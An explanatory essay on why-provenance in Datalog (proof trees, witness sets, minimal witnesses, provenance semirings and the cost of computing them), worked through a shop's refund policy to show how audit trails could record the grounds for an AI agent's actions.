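# Why-provenance in Datalog as a model for audit trails of AI agents' actions

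## Facts, rules and the question an audit has to answer

Datalog is a database language whose programs are sets of if-then rules. The software that runs a program, called an engine, applies the rules to stored facts until nothing new follows. Each new fact comes from particular rules and stored facts, so an engine can in principle explain it afterwards. A standard form of explanation is why-provenance, which consists of the sets of stored facts that suffice to derive a given conclusion.

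Explanations of this kind might also work for the actions of AI agents. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Agents send emails, change records and pay out money, and people who later review those actions need to know what they were based on.

Suppose a shop lets an agent handle refunds. The agent has refunded order o17, and a reviewer asks what justified the payment.

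### What the agent's log contains

A tool call is an agent's request to run a tool. The refund agent's tools read email, look up orders and make payments. A tool can also be a rule engine. *Cache the Knowledge, Not Just the Prompt* (Pinheiro, 2026) gives agents a single tool that accepts a fragment of Datalog. On each call, the tool checks the fragment, applies whatever differs from the agent's previous program, and returns the answer rows and a count of the facts that changed. The reply contains no derivation, so a stored copy of the call and reply would preserve the agent's query and its result, but not the grounds for the result.

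An audit trail is a stored record from which a reviewer can later establish what an agent did and on what grounds. The obvious candidate is a list of events in time order. For order o17 it might look like this:

```
09:02  read the customer's email about o17
09:02  stored damage_report(o17)
09:03  looked up delivery of o17      -> delivered
09:03  looked up approvals for o17    -> bo approved
09:04  paid the refund for o17
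```

Every line is accurate, but the lines don't help the reviewer much in working out why the model paid. The payment came after the email, the delivery lookup and the approval lookup, and the order would have been the same whether the model paid because of the damage, because of Bo's approval, or because the customer threatened to post a bad review.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, represents an agent run as a graph. It keeps times as labels on the nodes and deliberately omits any edge that means "came after". In one of its examples, an agent retrieves a webpage and later sends an email. A flat log contains both events but doesn't show whether the recipient's address came from the webpage, the user's instruction or the model's own reasoning.

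Finer logging cannot supply the missing relations. The software around the model can record directly that a step used one artifact and produced another. But to find out whether an artifact shaped a later step, someone has to rerun the agent, remove inputs, or track the flow of information during the run. To find out whether a piece of evidence supports an action, someone has to compare the contents of the two and judge. Wang and colleagues therefore advise builders of auditable agents to keep logging at the level of steps and spend the budget on replay and a protocol for judging support.

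Datalog is attractive here when the grounds for an action are facts in a database and the standard is a set of explicit rules. A machine can then apply the rules to check whether the facts support the action, so no annotator has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

### The refund policy as a Datalog program

The shop's policy has four rules:

```
r1  refund_ok(O)  :- delivered(O), damage_report(O).
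r2  refund_ok(O)  :- approved(P,O), authority(P).
r3  authority(P)  :- manager(P).
r4  authority(P)  :- delegates(Q,P), authority(Q).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters are variables. Under r1, any order O qualifies for a refund if it has arrived and has a damage report. Under r2, it also qualifies if some person P has approved the refund and P has authority. Managers have authority (r3), and so does anyone to whom a person with authority has delegated it (r4).

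The part to the left of `:-` is the head of the rule and the part to the right is its body. Every variable in the head must also occur in the body, so a rule can only derive conclusions about things that already appear in the facts.

Rule r4 is recursive because `authority` appears on both sides, so this one short rule covers delegation chains of any length. *Datalog* (Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu, 1995) introduces the language with a similar problem, finding all the stations that a passenger can reach from Odéon in the Paris metro. Relational calculus, long the standard for database languages, can find the stations within any fixed number of stops, such as three or ten, but cannot express the query for stations at any distance.

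The database holds six facts:

```
f1  delivered(o17).
f2  damage_report(o17).
f3  approved(bo,o17).
f4  manager(ann).
f5  delegates(ann,bo).
f6  delegates(bo,ann).
```

These are base facts, which the database stores and no rule derives. A derived fact follows from base facts by one or more rule applications. The two kinds never share a predicate (the name in front of the brackets). Here the derived facts use `refund_ok` and `authority`, and the base facts use the other five predicates. Database textbooks call the predicates of base facts extensional and those of derived facts intensional.

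Ann and Bo have delegated to each other, perhaps to cover holidays. That loop is harmless in practice, but it complicates the explanations.

Five of the six facts come from ordinary business records. A language model entered the other one, f2, after it read the customer's email and took it to be a report of damage. This makes f2 a model judgement, which is a fact or choice that a language model produces without a stated rule. The customer may have written, for example, that the box was dented but the lamp inside was fine. None of the four rules determines whether that counts as a damage report, so the model decided. Datalog does not distinguish between f1 and f2, so a derivation that uses f2 is as valid as one that uses f1.

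### Evaluation to a fixpoint

The simplest way to evaluate a program is to apply every rule to everything known so far, add the conclusions, and repeat. Write $K_0$ for the set of base facts. For any set of facts $K$, let $T(K)$ contain the base facts together with every conclusion that a single rule application can draw from facts in $K$. The engine computes

$$K_{i+1} = T(K_i)$$

and stops as soon as $K_{i+1} = K_i$. On the refund program this takes three rounds. The table lists the rule applications that become possible in each.

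| Round | Rule application | Conclusion | New? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 on f1, f2 | refund_ok(o17) | yes |
| 1 | r3 on f4 | authority(ann) | yes |
| 2 | r4 on f5, authority(ann) | authority(bo) | yes |
| 3 | r2 on f3, authority(bo) | refund_ok(o17) | no |
| 3 | r4 on f6, authority(bo) | authority(ann) | no |

Round 3 adds nothing, so the engine has reached a fixpoint, a set of facts that another round leaves unchanged. The fixpoint contains nine facts, six base and three derived.

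The process has to end, because rules never introduce new names. With three names (o17, ann and bo) and two derived predicates of one argument each, at most six derived facts are possible. Krötzsch points out in *Modern Datalog* that an engine can apply the rules in any order and will reach the same set of facts after finitely many steps. For a fixed program, the time needed to decide whether a fact follows grows at most polynomially with the size of the database. Both properties are useful for an audit. A reviewer with the same rules and base facts can repeat the evaluation years later on a different engine and must get the same answer.

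Anything outside the fixpoint counts as false. Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu connect this to the closed world assumption, under which one treats the database as complete. If the reviewer asks about some order o18 and `refund_ok(o18)` is not in the fixpoint, the policy gives no permission for that refund, even if the customer's lamp really did arrive broken and nobody had entered the report. (Rules that themselves test for a missing fact need negation, an extension of the language.)

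The simple method applies r1 to f1 and f2 in all three rounds and draws the same conclusion each time. It makes ten rule applications, counting repeats, to derive three facts. Semi-naive evaluation, which *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation* (2026) credits to Bancilhon and Ramakrishnan (1986), avoids this repetition. In each round after the first, the engine considers only rule applications that use at least one fact first derived in the previous round. It misses no conclusions, because if all the facts a rule application needs were available a round earlier, the engine has already made that application.

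To put this into practice, Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu, in *Evaluation of Datalog*, keep the newest facts in a separate relation, marked with a delta, and rewrite the rules to read from it. For the refund program that gives:

```
refund_ok(O)  :- approved(P,O), Δauthority(P).
authority(P)  :- delegates(Q,P), Δauthority(Q).
```

The bodies of r1 and r3 contain only base facts, which do not change during evaluation, so the engine applies those two rules once, in round 1. After round 1, `Δauthority` holds ann, and after round 2 it holds bo. The engine now makes only the five rule applications in the table.

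When a rule has two derived predicates in its body, a conclusion may combine a new fact with an old one, so the engine needs a rewritten version of the rule for each position in which the new fact can stand. Even with these extra versions, the semi-naive method needs far fewer rule matches. In *Datalog Evaluation*, Krötzsch (2025) counts 14, against 37 with the simple method, for a program that finds all paths along a chain of five points by joining shorter paths. Modern engines generally use the semi-naive method, according to *FlowLog* (2025).

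Both methods can lose explanations if the engine keeps only facts. In round 3, the engine derives `refund_ok(o17)` again, this time by r2. It already has that fact, so it discards the duplicate, which was the only sign that the refund had a second ground that doesn't involve the customer's email.

### Two proofs of one permission

A proof tree keeps the grounds. It is a tree with the explained fact at the root, base facts at the leaves and one rule application at each inner node. The children of an inner node are exactly the facts that the rule's body requires. For `refund_ok(o17)` there is a tree that goes through the damage report:

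```
refund_ok(o17)                     by r1
├── delivered(o17)                 f1
└── damage_report(o17)             f2
```

and a tree that goes through Bo's approval:

```
refund_ok(o17)                     by r2
├── approved(bo,o17)               f3
└── authority(bo)                  by r4
    ├── delegates(ann,bo)          f5
    └── authority(ann)             by r3
        └── manager(ann)           f4
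```

A fact is in the fixpoint of round-by-round evaluation if and only if it has a proof tree. Krötzsch shows that the fact first appears in the round equal to the height of its shortest proof tree, where height is the number of steps from the root down to the deepest leaf. The damage tree has height 1, so `refund_ok(o17)` appears in round 1. The approval tree has height 3, so r2 derives the same fact only in round 3.

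Neither tree contains f6, Bo's delegation to Ann, but a proof can use it. Ann has authority as a manager. Ann also has authority because Bo has it and has delegated to Ann, and Bo has it because Ann has it and has delegated to Bo. This reasoning is circular until it ends by applying r3, but it is a valid proof under the definition. One can insert these extra steps below `authority(ann)` in the approval tree, then below the new copy of `authority(ann)`, and so on without end. Calautti, Livshits and colleagues (2023), in *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, give a two-rule program with the same behaviour, in which a single fact has infinitely many proof trees.

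The damage tree and the approval tree are the only two proofs of `refund_ok(o17)` in which no fact appears below itself. Allowing loops makes the number of proofs infinite, but the collection of witness sets (the sets of base facts at the leaves) stays finite, because six base facts have only 64 subsets.

An engine that explains its results need not return every tree. The Nemo engine, for instance, by default returns the proof that best matches the steps it took. For order o17, that would presumably be the damage tree. A reviewer who sees only that tree could easily conclude that the refund depends entirely on the customer's email.

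Every proof tree also stops at the base facts. That seems natural for f4, since a personnel record can show that Ann is a manager. But a reviewer would want to know what f2 was based on, and the damage tree has nothing below that leaf, because the email is not in the database and no rule derived `damage_report(o17)` from it.

### Permission, sufficiency and reliance

"What justified the refund?" is an ambiguous question, and the refund program makes it possible to pull the meanings apart.

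The reviewer may be asking whether the rules permitted the refund. Evaluation is enough to answer this: `refund_ok(o17)` is in the fixpoint, so they did. The answer depends only on the rules and the base facts, so it would be the same if the agent had paid by accident or had never opened the order record.

Or the reviewer may want to know which facts would have been enough to permit the action. The leaves of the two trees show that f1 and f2 together would have been enough, and so would f3, f4 and f5 together. This is still not information about the agent, but the reviewer learns much more from it than from a bare yes. A reviewer who distrusts the model's reading of the email can remove f2 and see that the action is still permitted through Bo's approval. If the doubt is whether Ann delegated to Bo, removing f5 leaves the action permitted through the damage report, but removing both f2 and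 f5 leaves it without permission.

What the agent relied on is a separate question, about what happened in one particular run. The agent may have acted on the damage and ignored the approval, or the other way round. It may have taken both into account when either would have been enough. It may have responded to the threat of a bad review, which appears in no rule. In that last case, the rules still permitted the refund on either of two grounds, but neither was why the agent paid it. Similarly, an employer would want to know if a clerk paid a valid claim because the claimant was a friend.

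Wang and colleagues make the same distinction in research on agents. They note that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Conversely, a fact logged a minute before an action can fully support it but have played no part in causing it.

How much an auditor can learn about reliance from the rules depends on when they are applied. Suppose a policy engine, software outside the model, evaluates r1 to r4 before every payment and blocks any payment without a matching `refund_ok`. Then the payment depended on the derivation, because the engine would have blocked it without `refund_ok(o17)`. The proof trees explain why the payment went through, but not why the model proposed it. Without such a check, r1 to r4 are only a standard that the reviewer applies afterwards. Evidence of what influenced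 the model then has to come from elsewhere, for instance from rerunning the decision without Bo's approval.

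## Why-provenance: the sets of facts that suffice for a conclusion

A reviewer can't read infinitely many proof trees, but the trees for order o17 draw on only six base facts. Why-provenance keeps the base facts at the leaves of each tree and discards everything above them. For a fact α, a database D and a program Π,

$$\mathrm{why}(\alpha, D, \Pi) = \{\, \mathrm{support}(T) \mid T \text{ is a proof tree of } \alpha \,\}$$

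The support of a proof tree, also called its witness set, is the set of facts on its leaves, so a fact on several leaves counts once. Calautti and colleagues use this definition for Datalog.

The damage tree for `refund_ok(o17)` has the support {f1, f2}, and the approval tree has {f3, f4, f5}. The shortest of the trees that go round the delegation loop looks like this:

```
refund_ok(o17)                          by r2
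├── approved(bo,o17)                    f3
└── authority(bo)                       by r4
    ├── delegates(ann,bo)               f5
    └── authority(ann)                  by r4
        ├── delegates(bo,ann)           f6
        └── authority(bo)               by r4
            ├── delegates(ann,bo)       f5
            └── authority(ann)          by r3
                └── manager(ann)        f4
```

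Its support is {f3, f4, f5, f6}. Another trip round the loop adds more leaves with f5 and f6 but no new fact, so all the longer trees have the same support. The infinitely many trees therefore yield three witness sets:

$$\{f_1,f_2\},\quad \{f_3,f_4,f_5\},\quad \{f_3,f_4,f_5,f_6\}$$

The set {f1, f2, f3} is not a witness set. It is enough to permit the refund, but no proof uses exactly those facts, because r1 does not use Bo's approval. Every fact in a witness set is used in some proof, though it may be redundant. In the looped tree, f6 gives Ann an authority she already has as a manager. Loops can make a witness set much larger. In the two-rule program by Calautti and colleagues, the fact with infinitely many proofs has only two witness sets, and one of them is the whole database.

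### Minimal witnesses

Buneman, Khanna and Tan introduced the term why-provenance in *Why and Where* (2001). They wanted to trace the results of database queries to their sources, particularly in scientific databases, whose users need to know where a piece of data came from before they can trust it. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) restates the definitions for ordinary relational queries.

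Buneman and colleagues define a witness as any part of the database from which the query still returns the result. Of the 64 subsets of the refund database, 22 are witnesses, including {f1, f2, f3} and the full set of six. But 19 of the 22 do not match the leaves of any proof, and in a large database nearly all witnesses would contain unrelated records. The 2001 definition of why-provenance therefore includes only the witnesses that come from a proof, which Buneman and colleagues call the witness basis. For o17, these are the three witness sets above.

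This restriction loses no information. If a set of facts suffices for a conclusion, the conclusion has a proof tree whose leaves all lie in that set, so the set contains a witness set. Conversely, adding facts to a witness set cannot invalidate the proof, because the rules have no negation. The 22 sufficient subsets are therefore exactly those that contain {f1, f2} or {f3, f4, f5}.

A witness is minimal if removing any one of its facts would lose the conclusion. The approval set {f3, f4, f5} is minimal, but {f3, f4, f5, f6} is not, since the refund is still permitted without f6. Buneman and colleagues treat the minimal witnesses as a separate, smaller collection within why-provenance. The later definition for Datalog also keeps every support, minimal or not, but some authors use the name for the minimal sets alone. Spera (2026) does so in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, which represents the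 capabilities of a group of AI agents as facts, with rules for which capabilities together produce another. Spera then looks for the smallest sets of capabilities that lead to a forbidden state. Under Spera's usage, the refund has two witness sets. Anyone who specifies an audit log "with why-provenance" therefore needs to say whether the log should contain all witnesses or only the minimal ones.

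Minimal witnesses have the advantage that they don't depend on how someone wrote the rules. Suppose the shop adds a rule for damage reports that come with a photograph:

```
r5  refund_ok(O)  :- delivered(O), damage_report(O), photo(O).
```

This rule is redundant, because r1 already permits every refund that r5 permits. Adding r5 therefore never changes the policy's answers on any database. But if the database holds a photograph of the lamp as f7, r5 adds the set {f1, f2, f7} to the why-provenance of `refund_ok(o17)`, while the minimal witnesses stay the same. Cheney and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two queries that both return the rows of a table. The longer query also looks up some row with the same first entry, which gives some of the returned rows an extra witness set.

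It is also easy to test whether a set is a minimal witness. Pieris (2024), in *Explaining Answers to Datalog Queries*, gives the procedure: evaluate the program on the set alone, then again with each fact left out in turn. The conclusion must follow the first time and fail every other time. For {f3, f4, f5} that takes four evaluations. (Deciding whether an arbitrary set is the support of some proof tree can be far harder.)

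A reviewer can use the minimal witnesses to work out which errors would undermine the refund. The permission disappears only if at least one fact in each minimal witness is wrong. Here that requires an error in f1 or f2 and another in f3, f4 or f5, so no single error is enough, but any of six pairs is. In later work, Buneman and colleagues used minimal witnesses in this way to find which stored rows to delete to remove a row from a query's result. Assumption-based truth maintenance, an older AI technique for revising beliefs, relies on minimal sets of the same kind.

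For an audit, though, keeping only minimal witnesses can remove too much. If the policy engine had applied r5 and permitted the refund because of the photograph, it would have used the facts {f1, f2, f7}, but a log of minimal witnesses would omit that set.

### Unambiguous proof trees

We can also remove the delegation loop by restricting the trees instead of comparing the sets. In the looped tree, `authority(ann)` occurs twice. The upper occurrence depends on Bo's delegation, and the lower one depends on Ann's post as manager. If that post is enough to give Ann authority at the lower occurrence, it is also enough at the upper one.

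In *Computing the Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries via SAT Solvers*, Calautti, Livshits and colleagues consider explanations from such trees counterintuitive and admit only unambiguous proof trees. In an unambiguous tree, all occurrences of a fact have identical subtrees, so the tree proves each fact in only one way.

This condition excludes every loop. If a fact occurred below itself, the subtree under the upper occurrence would be identical to a smaller part of itself, which is impossible in a finite tree. For o17, only the damage tree and the approval tree remain, and the set with f6 is excluded.

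A plain ban on loops would have had the same effect on o17. The stronger condition matters when a fact occurs in two separate branches. Suppose that for expensive orders somebody has to approve the refund and somebody, possibly the same person, has to release the money:

```
r6  large_refund_ok(O)  :- approved(P,O), authority(P),
                           released(Q,O), authority(Q).
```

Bo has done both for some order, and now has authority both as a manager and as Ann's delegate. A proof tree for this refund contains `authority(bo)` on two separate branches, and can prove one from Bo's own post and the other from Ann's delegation. The tree has no loop, but its witness set contains both grounds for Bo's authority, although the refund needs only one. Unambiguous trees give two separate sets, one with Bo's post and one with the delegation. Calautti and colleagues make the same point with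 a network in which node d is accessible through node c, and c is accessible from either a or b. The natural explanations are "from a via c" and "from b via c", but a tree with no loop can still mix the two.

Pieris notes that the minimal witnesses are the same whether one starts from all proof trees, from those without loops or from the unambiguous ones. This is because any proof tree can be made unambiguous without adding new facts at the leaves, by choosing the shortest proof the tree contains for each fact and using it wherever that fact occurs.

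Unambiguous trees can still have supports that are not minimal. The tree that applies r5 to f1, f2 and f7 is unambiguous, so {f1, f2, f7} remains a support. Keeping it seems better for an audit, because the shop did write a rule about photographs, even if that rule is redundant, whereas nobody would cite a circular delegation as a ground for a refund.

### Products for joint use, sums for alternatives

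A witness set records which facts a proof used, but not how many times it used each one or how many proofs used the same set. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) keep this information in an algebraic expression whose variables are the names of the base facts. They multiply the expressions for facts that a rule uses together and add the expressions for different derivations of the same fact. The provenance of a derived fact is a sum with one term for each proof tree, and each term is the product of that tree's leaves.

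The algebra they need is a commutative semiring. It has an addition and a multiplication that work in any order and grouping, a 0 that changes nothing when added, and a 1 that changes nothing when multiplied. Multiplication distributes over addition, and anything times 0 is 0. There is no subtraction. Green and colleagues show that these laws are exactly those needed for standard query rewritings, such as joining tables in a different order, to leave the provenance unchanged. The laws do not make $f + f$ or $f \cdot f$ equal to $f$, so the expressions can count repeated uses of $f$.

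No one can write out a sum over infinitely many trees term by term, so Green and colleagues give each derived fact an unknown and turn the rule applications into equations. Write R for `refund_ok(o17)`, A for `authority(ann)` and B for `authority(bo)`. The five rule applications from the evaluation of the refund program give

$$R = f_1f_2 + f_3B$$
$$A = f_4 + f_6B$$
$$B = f_5A$$

The first equation, for instance, covers the two ways to obtain the permission: r1 on f1 and f2, or r2 on f3 and Bo's authority. Putting the third equation into the second gives

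$$A = f_4 + f_5f_6A$$

so A occurs on both sides, which is the delegation loop in algebraic form. An equation $x = ax + b$ has the solution $x = (1 + a + a^2 + \dots)\,b$, as one can see by replacing the x on the right with the whole right-hand side again and again. Here $a$ is $f_5f_6$ and $b$ is $f_4$. Hence

$$A = f_4\,(1 + f_5f_6 + (f_5f_6)^2 + \dots)$$

and, after substituting back,

$$R = f_1f_2 + f_3f_4f_5\,(1 + f_5f_6 + (f_5f_6)^2 + \dots)$$

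The term $f_1f_2$ represents the damage tree. Multiplying out the rest gives $f_3f_4f_5$ for the approval tree, $f_3f_4f_5^2f_6$ for the tree that goes round the loop once, and so on. The exponent of $f_6$ is the number of times the tree goes round the loop. An ordinary polynomial has finitely many terms, so for recursive programs Green and colleagues use formal power series, which may have infinitely many.

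Once a reviewer has the series, substituting values for the variables answers various questions without another evaluation of the program. Green and colleagues prove that the result is the same as if the engine had computed with those values from the start, provided that the values form a commutative semiring in which infinite sums behave well. "Plus" and "times" then take on whatever meaning they have for those values:

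| Question about o17 | Plus | Times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the refund permitted without f2? | or | and | yes |
| How many proof trees are there? | addition | multiplication | infinitely many |
| How reliable is the best proof, judged by its weakest fact? | the larger | the smaller | 0.8 |
| How many minutes does the quickest proof take to check? | the smaller | addition | 6 |

For the row on reliability, suppose the reviewer gives the model's reading of the email (f2) a score of 0.6, Bo's approval 0.9, Ann's delegation to Bo 0.8 and everything else 1. The damage proof scores 0.6 and the approval proof 0.8. The loop makes no difference, because adding steps to a proof can't raise the score of its weakest fact. For the last row, suppose f2 takes 15 minutes to check, f5 and f6 take 3 each, f3 takes 2, and f1 and f4 take 1 each. The damage proof takes 16 minutes to check and the approval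 proof 6, and each trip round the loop would add 6 more.

The reliability scores are not probabilities. Two proofs can share a fact, so their chances of being sound may not be independent. For probabilistic databases, Green and colleagues attach an event to each fact instead of a number, and calculate the probability at the end.

### From the series to a single merged set

Why-provenance is obtained from the series in two steps. The first step drops the coefficients, which count proofs with the same leaves, so each term becomes a collection of facts that records how many times each is used. Pieris treats this as a separate variant, more informative than why-provenance. In it, the tree with one trip round the loop uses f5 twice and f6 once, and the tree with two trips is a separate entry. The second step drops the exponents, so all the looped trees give the same set, {f3, f4, f5, f6}.

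Deleting every witness set that contains a smaller one leaves the minimal witnesses. Merging all the witness sets into one instead gives the lineage of the fact.

| Form of provenance | For `refund_ok(o17)` | What the last simplification removed |
|---|---|---|
| Series | $f_1f_2 + f_3f_4f_5 + f_3f_4f_5^2f_6 + \dots$ | |
| Why-provenance | {f1,f2}, {f3,f4,f5}, {f3,f4,f5,f6} | how often a proof uses a fact, and how many proofs use the same facts |
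| Minimal witnesses | {f1,f2}, {f3,f4,f5} | sets that contain a smaller witness |
| Lineage, merged from why-provenance | {f1,f2,f3,f4,f5,f6} | which facts belong together |

Lineage is the oldest of these notions. Cui and colleagues developed it for data warehouses, where an analyst may want to see all the source rows behind a total. Cheney and colleagues show its weakness with a query for travel agencies that offer boat tours. The database lists two boat tours by one agency, BayTours, and either tour, together with the agency's own entry, would put BayTours in the result. Lineage puts all three rows in one set, so a user can't tell from it that one tour would have been enough.

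The refund is a worse case because its lineage is the entire database, and would be the same if the policy required all six facts. A reviewer who found that the model had misread the email could not tell from the lineage whether the refund was still justified under the policy.

The names for these notions vary between papers. Green and colleagues use "why-provenance" for the single merged set and introduce "how-provenance" for their polynomials. They argue for the new notion partly with an example of two query results that have the same merged set {r, s}, although one follows from r alone and the other from s alone. The difference matters if r is less trustworthy than s. This is a good argument against merging, but collections of witness sets already distinguish the two results, since one has the set {r} and the other the set {s}. The series adds only information about repetition and the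 number of proofs, which seldom matter to someone deciding whether a refund was in order.

For facts, why-provenance looks like the right level of detail. Both lineage and the minimal witnesses can be computed from it. Cheney and colleagues point out that the minimal witnesses determine neither the lineage nor the full why-provenance. For example, f6 does not appear in any minimal witness for o17.

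### Putting the rules into the witness sets

A witness set contains no rules. The reviewer learns from {f3, f4, f5} that Bo approved the refund, that Ann is a manager and that Ann delegated to Bo. The set omits r2, r3 and r4, the rules by which those three facts amount to a permission. The series also omits the rules, since its variables stand for base facts only.

An audit often needs to establish which rules a decision depended on. Suppose the shop decides that Ann's delegation was only meant to cover the holiday roster, and that r4 should never have applied to refunds. The reviewer must then find the past refunds that depended on r4. Searching the witness sets for `delegates` facts would work here only because r4 is the one rule in this program that uses them. If the shop had two rules with the same body, one for statutory refunds and one for goodwill, the witness sets would not show which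 rule was used. In the series, the second rule would appear only as a coefficient of 2, which does not identify the rules it counts.

The repair is simple. Add a fact to the body of each rule that identifies the rule, and store those facts in the database:

```
r1  refund_ok(O)  :- rule(r1), delivered(O), damage_report(O).
r2  refund_ok(O)  :- rule(r2), approved(P,O), authority(P).
r3  authority(P)  :- rule(r3), manager(P).
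r4  authority(P)  :- rule(r4), delegates(Q,P), authority(Q).
```

The program permits the same refunds as before. But any proof that applies r4 now has `rule(r4)` among its leaves, and the engine needs no new machinery to report it. Writing r1 for the fact `rule(r1)` and so on, the minimal witnesses of the refund become

$$\{r_1,f_1,f_2\},\quad \{r_2,r_3,r_4,f_3,f_4,f_5\}$$

The reviewer can treat a rule like any other doubtful fact. If she removes `rule(r4)`, she finds that the refund of o17 would still have been permitted under r1. A rule's identifier can also include a version number, so that a refund from March can be traced to the rule as it stood in March.

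The identifiers also change which witnesses are minimal. The photograph set {f1, f2, f7} was redundant before because it contained {f1, f2}. With identifiers, the two sets become {r5, f1, f2, f7} and {r1, f1, f2}. Neither contains the other, so both are minimal. The minimal witnesses now depend on how the shop wrote its policy, which may be a drawback in database design but is useful to an auditor, who needs to see which clause of the written policy applied. Circular proofs still add no minimal witnesses, because removing a loop from a proof never introduces a new rule.

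Database researchers have had the same need. TRAMP, a set of tools by Glavic, Alonso and colleagues, helps people debug the mappings that convert data from one database's layout to another's. A wrong value may come from a faulty mapping applied to correct data, so TRAMP records the mappings and transformations that produced each piece of data as well as its ordinary data provenance.

Even with rule identifiers, a witness set is less than a proof. It does not show which rule derived which fact, and intermediate conclusions such as `authority(bo)` are missing. For o17, the reviewer can restore them by running r2, r3 and r4 on f3, f4 and f5, because those rules and facts allow only one proof. That isn't always so. Suppose the shop had defined delegation chains by joining shorter ones:

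```
chain(P,Q)  :- delegates(P,Q).
chain(P,R)  :- chain(P,Q), chain(Q,R).
```

If Ann delegates to Bo, Bo to Cy and Cy to Di, the engine can join the first two links and then add the last, or join the last two and then add the first. Both proofs use the same three facts and apply each rule the same number of times, so their witness sets are identical, with or without identifiers. The series gives them a coefficient of 2. Green and colleagues calculate the series for a program of this form on a single fact s that links a point to itself, and get $s + s^2 + 2s^3 + 5s^4 + 14s^5 + \dots$. The coefficients count the ways to group the links, but a reader can't recover the groupings from them.

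The main reason to keep the whole proof is that it is easier to check than a witness set. A checker can compare each step separately with the text of one rule, whereas someone who has only the witness set must first find a proof. The proof also shows the order in which the engine joined a chain, but an auditor will rarely care about that. A written-out proof tree can be very large, although engines can store its shared parts once in a derivation graph. Witness sets with identifiers are short enough to search, so they are well suited to finding every refund that needed r4.

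### When either reason would have been enough

When provenance lists two sufficient reasons for an action, it does not show which one the agent acted on. Suppose the agent pays in one run because of the damaged lamp and in another because of Bo's approval. If the database is the same in both runs, so is the provenance, including the exponents in its polynomial form.

Removing facts from the database and evaluating the rules again can miss the grounds for a conclusion. The permission for o17 survives the loss of either f2 or f3, so neither the damage report nor the approval was necessary. If only necessary facts counted as grounds, the refund would have none, even though it has two.

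If Bo never approved the refund, the damage report is part of the only minimal witness, and a policy engine could not have allowed the payment without it. When the database contains both his approval and the damage report, an auditor can't tell which one the engine used unless the engine logged the derivation it found.

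## How Datalog engines compute and record explanations

An engine can log a derivation with little extra work when it finds it. Answering questions about every possible derivation can be much harder, and for some programs no known method is fast on all databases. The work needed to produce an audit trail therefore depends on whether the trail has to hold one proof of each permission or all the witness sets.

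### The cost of checking a witness set

A reviewer may want to check whether a given set of facts is a witness set. Calautti and colleagues worked out how the difficulty of this check grows with the database while the program stays fixed. This measure, called data complexity, suits a shop with four rules and millions of orders.

For recursive programs, the test is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution (here, a proof) can be verified in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and every known algorithm for them takes more than polynomial time on some inputs. The result holds even for linear programs, in which no rule body has more than one derived predicate. The refund program, r1 to r4, is linear.

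Deriving a conclusion, by contrast, takes only polynomial time, because the engine may ignore facts it doesn't need. A reviewer can check whether {f3, f4, f5, f6} is enough to permit the refund by running the rules on those four facts. To check whether it is a witness set, she needs a proof that uses all four, including the redundant f6. Calautti and colleagues prove that this is hard by encoding 3SAT, a standard hard problem about Boolean formulas, as a question about witness sets for one linear program. For unambiguous proof trees, where the test is also NP-complete, they start from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a round trip can visit every node of a network exactly once.

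These proofs show that some linear programs are this difficult, but the refund program is not one of them. A set that contains Bo's approval needs one `manager` fact, and its delegations must form a single walk from that manager to Bo, possibly with repeated steps. A computer can test that quickly. A shop with a simple policy may never meet the worst case, but a recursive rule it adds later could cause it.

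The test is very easy without recursion. If the shop drops r4, every permission has one of two shapes: a delivery and a damage report for the same order, or an approval and a fact that the approver is a manager. The reviewer compares the set with the two shapes and checks that no fact is left over. Calautti and colleagues show that every non-recursive program has a finite list of such shapes, so one fixed first-order query can do the whole test. This puts the problem in AC0, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. With r4, the list of shapes is infinite because delegation chains can have any length.

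### Folding a proof tree into a graph

It is not obvious that the recursive case is even in NP, because the natural thing to verify is a proof tree, which can be exponentially larger than the database. Pieris gives an example in which every fact depends on two facts one level up, and both of those depend on the same two facts at the next level.

In the shop, the equivalent could be a dual-control rule. Each level has two officers, and an officer has authority only if both officers on the next level up have it. With 20 levels above the person who approves the refund, the top level of the proof tree has $2^{20}$ nodes, a little over a million. Those nodes refer to just two people, and there are only 40 officers in all.

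A derivation graph avoids this repetition by including shared parts of a proof only once. Its nodes are facts, and each rule application links a conclusion to its premises. The proof for the 40 officers then needs one node for each officer's authority.

Merging identical subtrees turns a tree into such a graph. In the looped tree for order o17, only the two leaves with f5 can merge, because the tree proves `authority(ann)` and `authority(bo)` in two different ways each. Keeping only one proof of each would remove f6 from the leaves and so produce a proof with a different witness set.

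Calautti and colleagues therefore cannot limit each fact to one proof. They first shorten the tree, then limit how many different proofs of any single fact it contains, and finally merge the identical parts. Each step preserves the set of facts at the leaves, and the final graph has polynomial size. The test is in NP because every witness set has such a graph, and a checker can compare each of the graph's steps with the rules. Unambiguous trees don't need the first two steps, since they prove each fact in only one way.

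### Why one proof is cheap

A log of decisions doesn't have to test arbitrary sets of facts. When r1 produces `refund_ok(o17)`, the engine already has the rule, the values of the variables and the premises in memory. If it writes these down whenever it derives a new fact, the log for the refund program has three entries:

```
authority(ann)    by r3 from f4
refund_ok(o17)    by r1 from f1, f2
authority(bo)     by r4 from f5, authority(ann)
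```

The premises of each entry are base facts or conclusions of earlier entries, so a reviewer who follows the entries back from any conclusion never loops and always reaches base facts. These facts form a witness set, which she finds without a search.

The program's full derivation graph contains all five rule applications, including the one that closes the delegation loop. *Declarative Debugging for Datalog with Aggregation*, by Dachselt, Gerlach and colleagues, distinguishes such a graph of possible derivations from the proof graph of a run, which contains only the rule applications that added a fact. The paper shows that the proof graph never has a cycle.

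Recording only the first derivation of each fact can also make the proof graph far smaller. The program from the previous section defines delegation chains by joining shorter chains. On 1,000 people who each delegate to the next, it derives 499,500 chains, but there are about 166 million ways to join two chains into a longer one. A log of first derivations has one entry per chain, whereas the full graph has an average of more than 300 rule applications per chain.

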